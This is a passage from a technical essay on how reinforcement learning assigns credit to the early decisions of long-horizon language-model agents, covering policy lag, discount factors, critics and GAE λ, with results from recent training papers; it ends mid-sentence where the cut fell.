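A mark out of 100 can carry more than a pass or fail. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number has a theoretical ceiling of 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The reviewer's consistency sets a lower limit. Suppose the quality of projects varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the marks for equally good projects vary with a standard deviation of 10. If both follow bell curves, a mark carries

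$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{20^2}{10^2}\right)\approx 1.2\ \text{bits}$$

about the quality of the project. A pass-or-fail verdict from the same reviewer, with the pass mark set at the average, would carry about 0.5 bits. Grading roughly doubles the information in this example, which is useful but tiny beside a factor of a million. Its greater benefit comes when no project passes. Pass-or-fail marks are then all the same, whereas grades can still separate a nearly finished project from a hopeless one.

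### Eight rounds in six months

A company with enough computers can make up for a shortage of bits by running more projects at once. Ten thousand agents working in parallel would produce up to 10,000 bits every three weeks. At ten million tokens each, they would write 100 billion tokens per round, about 1% of the text in Ord's estimate for GPT-4. But the company would still have to wait until day 21 for the rewards, however many computers it bought.

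If the company waits for every three-week project to finish before updating the model, a six-month run has room for only eight rounds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. Nine months would allow 13 rounds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with 10,400 updates, which would take about 600 years at three weeks each.

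The agent may still learn a lot from eight rounds with excellent data, given how quickly some models improve. With 10,000 marks per round, each update would be far less noisy than usual, and the trainers could split a round's data into several smaller updates. But the agent would have only eight chances to try out what it has learned. Some lessons also have to come in order, and running projects in parallel can't shorten that sequence. For example, an agent that analyses data badly gains nothing from good data, as the previous section explained, so it can learn to choose good data only after a round has improved its analysis.

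### Training while projects are still running

The eight-round schedule also wastes hardware, because the machines that compute updates sit idle for three weeks at a time. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system for language models, contrasts this synchronous approach with asynchronous training, which uses finished attempts for updates while others are still running. If a company started some projects every day, some would also finish every day after the first three weeks.

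Learning from a project that takes weeks is difficult because the model changes while the project is under way. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) defines *policy lag* as the age, in updates, of the model that produced an attempt. With one update a day, every three-week project would have a lag of 21 by the time its reward arrived. The update would then make the current model more or less likely to repeat what a model 21 versions older had done.

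Trainers try to correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

where μ is the probability that the old model gave to the token a_t after the text h_t, and π_θ is the probability that the current model gives it. If the current model is twice as likely to write the token, the token counts double. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the attempt. Over ten million tokens, even an average ratio of 1.001 multiplies out to a number with more than 4,000 digits. Trainers therefore treat tokens separately or cap the ratios, and both shortcuts bias the update.

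In their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor, who lead General Reasoning, a London company that trains agents for long tasks, report that a lag of up to eight steps is normally acceptable in their experience. They have not published measurements to support this. *Stale but Stable* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilise asynchronous training, also uses eight updates as the larger of its two settings. Smaller lags can also cause problems. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that admitting older attempts slowed learning in the early stages of mathematics training.

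If the limit is eight, three-week projects allow one update every 2.6 days. After the first three weeks, the rest of a six-month run has room for about 60 updates. But an update on day 30 can affect a whole project only if the project starts on or after that day, so its mark arrives on day 51 at the earliest. Overlapping projects makes updates smoother and more frequent, but it still takes three weeks to see the result of changing the agent. Switching a running project to the newest model would keep its later actions up to date, but its first decisions, which have the longest-lasting consequences, would still come from the model it started with.

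The figure of eight updates can't be a general law, because it ignores the size of each update. *FlashREINFORCE* separates lag from *policy drift*, which is how far the current model's token probabilities have moved from the old model's. Halving the size of each update would probably allow roughly twice the lag, but the model would also learn about half as much from each update. The trainers have to limit something closer to the total change in the model over three weeks, and making smaller updates more often doesn't remove that limit.

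Older reinforcement learning tolerated old data much better. For example, agents that learned Atari games could reuse stored games from far back in training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that an untrained agent can tolerate biased updates because almost any change improves it, while pre-training has already tuned a language model so finely that most changes make it worse. This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

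Taylor and Taylor say that when episodes take weeks, updates must eventually wait and the hardware sits idle. They propose training on a critic's prediction before the real reward arrives, an approach covered in the section on critics.

### The episodes that developers train on now

*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba uses to train its Qwen models on software tasks lasting hours. In the main task, an agent builds a whole software repository from a written description. A model with 122 billion parameters took 1.93 hours per attempt on average. The system makes 16 attempts at each task, and the slowest of the 16 took 2.96 hours on average. With Alibaba's flagship, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, the slowest attempt took at least four hours on 61% of the tasks with complete records. An attempt by the flagship ran to about 700,000 tokens.

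The method is related to GRPO and has no critic. A separate model scores each finished repository using independently written tests, and it can still give credit for the parts that work when an agent reaches its time limit. As in GRPO, the system applies the same advantage to everything it selects from an attempt for training. This can include the work of helper agents and the summaries the agent wrote when its context filled up. The model reads error messages and other tool output but doesn't learn to predict them, so most of the information an agent meets during a long project produces no direct training signal.

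The flagship model's training run had 48 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, for a total of about 24,600 attempts and 17 billion tokens. The model's score on a benchmark of repository building rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. The run took 75 hours, or one update every 1.6 hours, even though single attempts often took longer. In the experiments with the smaller model, Wang and colleagues kept the average lag to 1 or 1.5 updates, well below General Reasoning's limit of eight.

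This is good evidence that a few dozen updates can improve a strong model on tasks lasting several hours. It provides little evidence about foresight, because the experiments compare ways of scheduling the hardware, and an agent that merely made fewer coding mistakes would also have scored higher. The training run was also short enough that six like it, one after another, would fit within the three-week project.

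Other published systems use shorter episodes. *VSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, stops an attempt after two and a half hours, and *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, stops after 45 minutes. Time limits can affect what the model learns. *VSearcher* excludes attempts that run out of time from its updates, except that it uses their scores for comparison, and *ScienceIDE* excludes attempts that were cut short. QwenGyre discards an attempt if no valid score arrives within the total time allowed. If good long-range work tends to take longer, these rules will remove some of the episodes the model could have learned it from.

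The longest training episodes with published details appear to last hours, not days or weeks, although companies may well train on longer ones without saying so. Finished models can work for much longer. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours optimising a piece of low-level software without human help, making over 1,000 tool calls, but this was a demonstration and the model did not learn from the result.

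### The slowdown that did not come

The information argument led some people to expect AI progress to slow. In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarized their reasoning in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*. As tasks get longer, an AI must do many days' worth of work before anyone can check it, so a simple policy gradient gets less reward signal per unit of computation. Companies had also increased the computation for reinforcement learning by many orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and o3, and could not immediately repeat that increase.

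Progress still stayed fast. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI systems complete half the time. Patel offered a prize for good answers to a set of questions, including why progress stayed fast.

One explanation is that companies now get far more learning out of the same hardware. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suspects that fixing blunders matters more than clever ideas, and repeats a story that the first GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers at too low a precision. In a different essay, Ord estimated very poor returns from extra reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the public data are thin and that better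 algorithms can make a large difference. In one comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO as computation grew.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December to solve the same share. If training attempts shrank by a similar factor, the same number of tokens would produce eight or nine times as many final rewards. That could offset a good deal of the growth in task length, but not a millionfold increase.

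*Why is AI still scaling?* instead credits better pre-training, better data and better products such as Claude Code. Its author thinks reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that models gained in pre-training, and notes that several big jumps in ability came with newly pre-trained models. If so, the information argument could be right about outcome rewards without implying a slowdown, because the progress came from other sources. The evidence is an outsider's interpretation of model release dates, and the companies changed many things at once.

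Goedecke also suggests that agents improved through traits other than intelligence, such as persistence, working memory and familiarity with common tools. This is plausible because an agent may use a single habit, such as not giving up too early, hundreds of times in a long task, so outcome rewards could teach it in comparatively few episodes. Goedecke also suggests that people can no longer judge how fast AI is improving, but this is less convincing for tasks with results that anyone can check. Models may also apply planning ability from pre-training or shorter tasks to longer ones, as a later section discusses.

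These explanations can all be partly true, and the sources that propose them don't test them against one another. They also leave out a simpler explanation, which is that the prediction was about training on tasks where a mark takes days to arrive, and published training hasn't reached that point. AI systems do in hours what takes people days, so the tasks used in training could grow longer in human time without a matching growth in episode length. Better agents also waste fewer steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. But neither working faster nor wasting fewer steps speeds up an outside process that the task depends on. If a project requires a cell culture that takes three weeks to grow, a faster agent still waits three weeks for its mark.

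## How does discounting shorten the horizon?

Even when the agent's mark does arrive after three weeks, it may have almost no influence on the updates to early actions. Like the developers of OpenAI Five, many trainers multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. They then maximise the *discounted return*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the sum of the rewards weighted in this way. From action t onwards it is

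$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

If the only reward is a mark R after the last action T, this is just γ^(T−t) R.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the *discount horizon*, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. A reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its weight, so the horizon isn't a cut-off. The *half-life*, the delay at which half the weight remains, is about 0.69/(1−γ), or 69 steps when γ = 0.99.

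For the research agent, small differences in γ matter enormously:

| γ per action | Discount horizon | Half-life | Weight of the final mark for the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 minutes | 69 minutes | about 10⁻¹³² |
| 0.999 | 17 hours | 12 hours | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.9999 | 7 days | 5 days | 5% |
| 0.99998 | 35 days | 24 days | 55% |

To keep half the weight over all 30,240 actions, γ must be about 0.999977. The effect of a discount factor also depends on what counts as a step. If the trainers applied 0.99 once a day instead of once a minute, the first day's decisions would keep 82% of the mark.

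### Discounting as a risk of cancellation

A discount has the same effect as a constant risk that the episode will suddenly stop. Let H be the random length of an episode. The agent collects the reward at step h only if the episode lasts that long, so, as Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, show,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]=\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}P(H\ge h)\,\mathbb{E}[r_h]$$

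If every step carries a 1% risk of stopping, P(H ≥ h) is 0.99^(h−1), which is ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99. Training the research agent with this γ is therefore like giving it a project that the company might cancel each minute with probability 1%. Such an agent would have little reason to consider day 19 when choosing a dataset.

Other patterns of stopping risk correspond to other discounts. A known deadline gives full weight to every step before it and none to steps after it. A later section discusses whether value estimates should extend past a time limit. Stopping risk and discounting are equivalent only if the agent cannot influence when the episode stops. Mandal and colleagues contrast their setting with tasks such as those in robotics, where the learner controls the episode's length by finishing the job.

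### When discounting changes the best plan

Discounting makes an agent short-sighted when some rewards arrive before the end of the episode. Suppose the trainers add a reward of 0.3 for a polished interim report at the end of the first week. Writing it takes time away from the main experiment, which lowers the chance of a final pass from 80% to 40%. Without discounting, writing the report is the worse choice, with an expected return of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 against 0.8. If γ halves the value of a reward two weeks away, writing the report becomes the better choice, at 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 against 0.4.

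With a single mark at a fixed time, discounting cannot reverse a choice in this way. The value of an action is

$$Q_\gamma(s_t,a)=\gamma^{\,T-t}\,P(\text{pass}\mid s_t,a)$$

and the factor γ^(T−t) is the same for every action available at step t. The plan with the best chance of a pass is still the best plan, even when γ is 0.99.

A stricter limit on the horizon would count only rewards that arrive within one token. If a model were trained this way to write summaries, with one score for each finished summary, the final token would get all the credit or blame. Earlier tokens would get none, so the model would go on writing them as it did before training. It would not learn to write short-sighted summaries, because nothing would teach it to prefer an early reward. If the trainers also scored each token as it appeared, the same limit would teach the model to pick whichever token scored best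 at that moment.

Discounting a single mark does still damage the training signal. With γ = 0.9999, the research agent's first action gets only 5% as much credit as its last. By itself this would only make the early updates smaller, because their noise shrinks as much as their signal. But in a neural network, where decisions share parameters, the faint signal from the first action also competes with much stronger noise from later ones. If all the actions share the same parameters and would be equally noisy without discounting, the number of projects needed to learn a decision at step t changes by the factor

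$$\frac{n_\gamma(t)}{n_1(t)}=\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2k}}{\gamma^{2(T-t)}}$$

For the first action this is about 70. For the last action it is about one-sixth, because discounting has reduced the noise from everything before it. Here discounting shortens the effective horizon and leaves the best plan alone. (A network too small to get every decision right would also tend to sacrifice the early ones.)

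Most agents can choose when to submit their work, so discounting can also change the best time to submit. Suppose the research agent has a 70% chance of a pass if it submits after one week and a 90% chance if it uses all three. With the γ that halves the mark over three weeks, the early submission is worth 0.7 × 0.79 = 0.56 and the late one 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the agent should submit after one week. The late submission is worth more only if γ exceeds about 0.999988. If failure loses a point instead of earning zero, an agent that expects to fail has a reason to delay, because discounting shrinks a later penalty.

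*GEM* (2025) shows the preference for finishing early in a simple game. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the hidden number was higher or lower. The best strategy is to keep halving the range, which takes about 5.6 turns. Smaller values of γ brought the model closer to that number of turns. In this game a quick solution is also a good one, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when thorough work takes longer.

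### Why trainers discount anyway

In a task that never ends, rewards can add up to infinity, but discounting them with γ below 1 keeps the total finite. Discounting also guarantees that standard methods for computing values converge, because each round of calculation multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A three-week project doesn't need discounting to keep its total finite, because it ends.

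Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) also give a statistical reason for shortening the horizon in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They studied an agent that estimates a model of its environment from limited data and then computes the best plan for that model. The further ahead the agent plans, the more chances it has to exploit errors in the model. A lower γ can therefore produce a better plan, even when the agent's true goal involves more distant rewards.

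Their bound on the loss has a term for each side of this trade-off. Let γ_eval be the discount in the true goal and γ the one the agent plans with. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

The left-hand term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The right-hand term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks with n, the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Π_γ is the set of policies that could be best under some version of the environment's dynamics. With γ = 0, there is normally just one such policy, which always takes the largest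 immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, the set grows to include almost every policy, and the agent can more easily pick one that fits the noise in its data.

The bound has the right trend but is too loose to be useful numerically. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 samples of each, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, it never falls below 99, while the largest possible loss is 100. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues provide much better evidence. They generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short records of experience. They measured performance at γ_eval = 0.99, but the best γ for planning averaged less than about 0.65 and rose as the agent got more data. They found the same pattern in a program that plans by simulating possible futures. With few simulations, looking further ahead made its decisions worse, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations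 grew from 5,000 to 100,000.

Later researchers call this *regularisation*, the general term for restricting a learner so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in its data. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, notes that nobody has yet applied these ideas systematically to language models.

The argument no longer applies when there is a single reward at a fixed time. The available actions then rank in the same order under every γ above zero, so lowering γ doesn't shrink the set of policies that could be best. It can still reduce the noise from early actions, as in the calculation above, but this helps late decisions and harms early ones.

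### OpenAI Five

OpenAI lengthened the horizon of OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 system, as the system improved. In a progress report, OpenAI (2018) described raising γ from 0.998, a half-life of 46 seconds, to 0.9997, a half-life of five minutes. A five-minute half-life was very long for the time. The longest in the paper that introduced PPO, the method used to train OpenAI Five, was half a second.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures the discount horizon in seconds of game time and reports that it grew from 60 to 840 seconds over the whole project. Matches lasted about 45 minutes, so the horizon was always shorter than a match:

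| Discount horizon | Half-life | Weight of a victory 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 42 seconds | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 180 seconds | 2 minutes | about 0.00003% |
| 360 seconds | 4 minutes | 0.06% |
| 840 seconds | 10 minutes | 4% |

To test whether the longer horizon helped, the developers took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training copies of it with different horizons, including 180 seconds. Win rates rose as the horizon increased, up to between 6 and 12 minutes, with diminishing returns. The gain didn't come only from extra training, because the copy kept at 180 seconds was also trained further. The developers concluded that their method could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes.

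Increasing the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds made little difference. A second agent, trained from scratch with the final version of the code, never used a horizon longer than 360 seconds, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. A six-minute horizon is evidently enough to play a 45-minute game at a superhuman level.

Intermediate rewards probably explain much of this. OpenAI Five also earned rewards for things like gathering resources and killing opponents, which usually help a team to win later. Its opening moves could therefore be trained on their effects within a few minutes. A simpler one-against-one version rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, below the developers' best one-against-one agent. So OpenAI Five is only weak evidence that a short discount horizon would be enough for an agent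 with a single final reward. Its training also used a setting called λ, a separate source of decay that the next section explains.

### When episodes outgrow the discount horizon

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) studied a task whose length they could vary. A genetic algorithm searches for a hidden string of n bits by trying random variations of its best guess. At each step, the agent chooses how many variations to try. Its reward is the improvement in the guess minus the number of evaluations used, so it gets rewards throughout the episode.

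With the usual γ of 0.99, the discount horizon is 100 steps. When n was 50, good policies took about 67 steps, and agents trained with DDQN, a method that learns a value for each action, matched a policy derived from theory. When n was 100, episodes grew to about 150 steps, and the agents did 8% worse than that policy. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the agents did worse because episodes were longer than the horizon, so they tried other values of γ. The table gives the average number of evaluations per bit for the best policy found, so lower is better.

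| γ | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.61 | 6.71 | 7.72 | 8.21 |
| 0.99 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| 0.995 | 5.01 | 5.86 | 6.72 | 7.20 |
| 0.9998 | 4.93 | 5.51 | 5.88 | 6.13 |
| 1 | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| Policy derived from theory | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |

Discounting clearly hurt these agents, but the evidence for a threshold at 100 steps is weaker, because removing the discount also helped on the 50-bit task, where episodes were already shorter than the horizon. This makes sense because a reward 67 steps away has lost about half its weight.

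Two other results complicate the explanation. When the researchers subtracted a constant from every reward, which encourages DDQN to explore, γ = 0.99 became the best setting and reached 5.99 on the 300-bit task, better than any result in the table for that size. The agents' trouble with long episodes must have come partly from too little exploration. For PPO, raising γ did not consistently improve results. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to noise. In episodes of equal length, the variance of the return stayed near 20 with γ = 0.99 but rose steeply with length when they removed the discount.

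### Language models mostly go undiscounted

Developers of language models usually avoid the problem by setting γ to 1. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, nearly all training frameworks do this, and few researchers have explored other values. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on simulated household tasks and science experiments with one undiscounted pass-or-fail reward at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also maximises the expected value of a single final reward without discounting.

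The exceptions mostly use discounting to save steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is a web-search agent that averages 23 reasoning steps per task. If an attempt with T steps is correct and earns a reward r, step i receives r × γ^(T−i), so the opening steps of a short success get more credit than those of a long one. Moonshot AI did not publish the value of γ. It applies the decay only to correct attempts, which avoids rewarding the agent for postponing a failure. However, shorter attempts were not always better. The company found that improving the agent's memory management led it to take 30% more steps and perform better.

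*IterResearch* (2025), another research agent, uses γ = 0.995. At the third step, the discounted reward is 7.8% higher for an episode that succeeds in 5 steps than for one that succeeds in 20. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts from turn to turn but also rewards individual turns, so its discount can change which plan is best even when the number of turns is fixed.

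Papers disagree about whether discounting is compatible with GRPO. *GEM* treats the two as incompatible because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. But *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used GRPO with a discount on four language models and got shorter answers with about the same average accuracy. Trainers can combine the two by reducing each attempt's overall mark according to its length before comparing marks within the group. On easy tasks, where all 16 attempts may pass, GRPO normally makes no update. With a discount, the marks differ slightly by length, and dividing by their standard deviation scales those small differences up to the usual size of GRPO advantages. This creates strong pressure to be brief even if γ is extremely close to 1.

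The same paper proves that, when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy puts correctness first and uses length only to choose between equally correct strategies. Stronger discounting makes the model give up some correct answers in exchange for shorter ones. *ProCredit* (2026) found this loss of accuracy in agents trained with γ = 0.95. Their attempts were 9% shorter than GRPO's with a 4-billion-parameter model and 20% shorter with a 9-billion-parameter one, and accuracy fell more where attempts shortened more. Most of the losses were on medium and hard tasks, which need the extra steps.

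How close to 1 the discount factor needs to be depends on the length of the task. With the factor of 0.995 used in *IterResearch*, the first of 23 steps would receive 90% of the final reward, while the first of the research agent's 30,240 actions would receive about 10⁻⁶⁶ of it.

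## Can a learned critic carry the final reward back to early decisions?

Even without a discount, the research agent's first decision shares the final mark with 30,239 other actions. Training may be able to credit that decision sooner with a *critic*, or value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from any point in an attempt. With a single pass-or-fail mark, its prediction V(s) is the estimated probability that a project in state s will pass.

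In the earlier example, the pass rate is 60% with dataset A and 40% with dataset B. An accurate critic predicts 0.5 before the choice and 0.6 as soon as the agent picks A. That rise of 0.1 is the advantage of choosing A, and it is available in the first hour, before three weeks of chance events affect the outcome.

The critic has to learn these numbers from final marks, so it adds no information beyond those marks. With only the marks to learn from, it would still need about 100 projects to tell the two datasets apart. But a critic can apply what it has learned to new cases, and developers usually start it from a pre-trained language model, which may already contain useful information about what makes a dataset unreliable.

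### How λ divides the credit

The change in outlook over one step is the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

*Generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE, adds up these errors from step t onwards and gives less weight to later ones:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. With no discount (γ = 1) and a single final reward R, the sum becomes

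$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\big[V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big]+\lambda^{T-t}\big[R-V(s_T)\big]$$

The real reward appears only in the last term, so it reaches a token k steps earlier with weight λ^k. Everything else in the formula comes from the critic's predictions.

| λ | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹⁸² |
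| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | about 10⁻³⁶ |
| 0.999888 | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At λ = 0, an action's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction over the next step. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving R − V(s_t). This gives the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline that changes as the project progresses. For the project whose predicted chance of passing had reached 95% by day 20, a pass then gives the last day's actions an advantage of only 0.05.

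The decay has the same form as discounting, but λ reduces only the reward's direct influence and replaces that influence with the critic's predictions. OpenAI Five used both discounting and λ, so a victory k steps away had a direct weight of (γλ)^k.

### When a small λ loses nothing

If the critic is exact, its prediction at any state equals the average of its predictions one step later. The first temporal-difference error, δ_t, then averages to the true advantage, and every later error averages zero. Shrinking the later errors removes noise without changing the expected update. With a perfect critic, λ = 0 would therefore be the best choice, and the final reward would not need to be carried back to early decisions.

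An inaccurate critic does little harm at λ = 1, because its error at s_t only shifts the baseline, which doesn't bias the update. With a smaller λ, the critic's errors at states after the action also enter the update, and they can bias it because they can differ between actions.

Suppose the critic has the datasets the wrong way round and predicts 0.45 after A and 0.55 after B. Its predictions come right k steps later, when the first real results appear. The expected advantage of choosing A is then

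$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A]=(0.45-0.50)+\lambda^k(0.60-0.45)=-0.05+0.15\,\lambda^k$$

This is positive only if λ^k is greater than one-third. Below that, training teaches the agent to pick the worse dataset. Credit has to carry back to the decision only from the step where the critic's prediction becomes correct, rather than from the end of the episode.

### The collapse of PPO on long reasoning

PPO's usual λ of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, used this value to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. The model's answers became much shorter, and it scored only 5.6% on AIME, a hard American competition for school students.

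The ByteDance team traced the collapse to the critic, which it had initialized from a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. Reward models tend to give unfinished text a low score, so the critic's predictions rose as an answer grew, and early tokens got undeserved positive advantages. According to Yuan and colleagues, this biased the model toward short answers. Taylor and Taylor report good unpublished results with Llama 2 from the same starting point, but Llama 2 could handle only about 4,000 tokens.

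The critic's training had a second fault. Many implementations train V(s_t) towards the target Â_t + V(s_t), which also depends on λ. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no weight in the target for a token a few hundred positions from the end, so the critic mostly learns to match its own later predictions.

The ByteDance method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on finished answers from a fixed version of the model. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a smaller λ for the policy. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, it scored 41.9%, against 35.8% for GRPO. (The paper's headline rise from 5.6% to 49.0% compares an 8,000-token run with a 16,000-token one.) The team also varied the policy's λ while the critic kept λ = 1:

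| λ for the policy | Weight of the mark after 100 tokens | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 41.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 29.4% |

This is fairly good evidence that a critic can carry credit over thousands of tokens. At 0.95, the final reward directly reached almost none of the tokens in a long answer, yet the model did much better than when every token received the reward at full strength.

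The evidence for setting the critic's λ separately is weaker. The run without separate settings scored the same as the λ = 1 run on three of four measures, so it may have used λ = 1 for both.

### Tying λ to the length of the answer

A fixed λ gives the final mark far more weight in short answers than in long ones. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, also from ByteDance, therefore set the policy's λ by the answer's length L:

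$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The quantity 1/(1−λ), the span over which errors keep substantial weight, is then αL, a fixed share of the answer. For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so the weight of the mark at the first token is

$$\lambda^L=\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

The length cancels. An answer of 1,000 tokens and a project of ten million give their first tokens the same share of the mark, and that share depends only on α:

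| α | Weight at the first token | Weight halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.005% |
| 0.4 | 8% | 29% |
| 1.09 | 40% | 63% |

*VAPO* used α = 0.05 and scored 60% on AIME 2024. It scored 45% with a fixed λ, 33% without separate settings for the critic, and 11% without pretraining the critic. The best critic-free method in the comparison scored 50%. The 15-point gain over a fixed λ can't come from carrying the final reward to the start of the answer, because at α = 0.05 the first token gets two billionths of that reward. The gain more likely comes from spreading credit over a longer span, which grows from 20 tokens to 400 in an 8,000-token answer. The critic still has to cover the rest of the answer.

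VAPO's lead over critic-free methods has not held in every comparison. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on smaller Qwen models. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, VAPO scored 32.0% against GRPO's 35.4% with 4 billion parameters, and 37.6% against 38.5% with 8 billion.

Two papers from August 2026 support values of λ much closer to 1. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so that any failure to approach 100% accuracy would point to a fault in the method. After they changed PPO's limit on how far each update can move the policy, training was stable at λ = 1 but not at 0.99.

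Part of the trouble was that the critic could predict pass probabilities below 0 or above 1. Another part was that its targets, computed with λ = 0.99, consisted largely of its own predictions. This was hard to see because trainers usually check a critic by its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in its targets that its predictions account for. The overlap between targets and predictions raised this measure almost to 1 while the agent's training remained unstable. Training the critic on real marks removed this misleading effect.

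Even with a better critic, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest but then lost accuracy on new ones. λ = 1 avoided this drop but learned more slowly. The best compromise was α = 0.4, which carries 8% of the final reward back to the first token. In larger tests, Qi and colleagues' method matched or beat one that compares 16 answers per problem, while using one answer per problem and the same total number of answers. The comparison doesn't count the compute needed to run the critic.

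*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) used λ = 0.999888 so that 40% of the final reward would reach the first of 8,192 tokens. This value clearly beat λ = 1 on a mixture of reasoning tasks, though with only two runs per setting. Several earlier studies missed this narrow range because they compared λ = 1 with values such as 0.95. For a ten-million-token project, even α = 0.4 requires a λ of 0.99999975.

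### How well critics judge single steps

A critic can predict the final reward well and still be poor at comparing decisions. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) showed this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They estimated the true value of each intermediate state by having the model finish the solution from there 256 times. They also sampled five candidates for the next step and checked whether PPO's critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic picked the best step hardly more often than it would have by chance, although the critics in these experiments had explained variances of 0.7 to 0.9. Much of the variation in reward probably comes from differences in problem difficulty, which a critic can predict without identifying which steps of a solution matter.

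Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with nine fresh continuations from each step. Each update took longer, but the method reached PPO's best accuracy in one-third to two-thirds of the time PPO took. Restarting a mathematics solution only requires giving the model the text written so far. Restarting the research agent from its first hour would require a copy of its whole working environment and up to three more weeks for every continuation.

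Newer critics have much the same weakness. In the TPPO experiments, Wang and colleagues checked whether a standard critic's prediction moved in the right direction between points a tenth of an answer apart. The prediction moved the right way 50.3% of the time at the first check and 45.9% at the last. In one wrong solution, a false claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by nearly 4.

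Their remedy uses Bayes' rule. If V is the true probability of a pass, each new token changes its log-odds by

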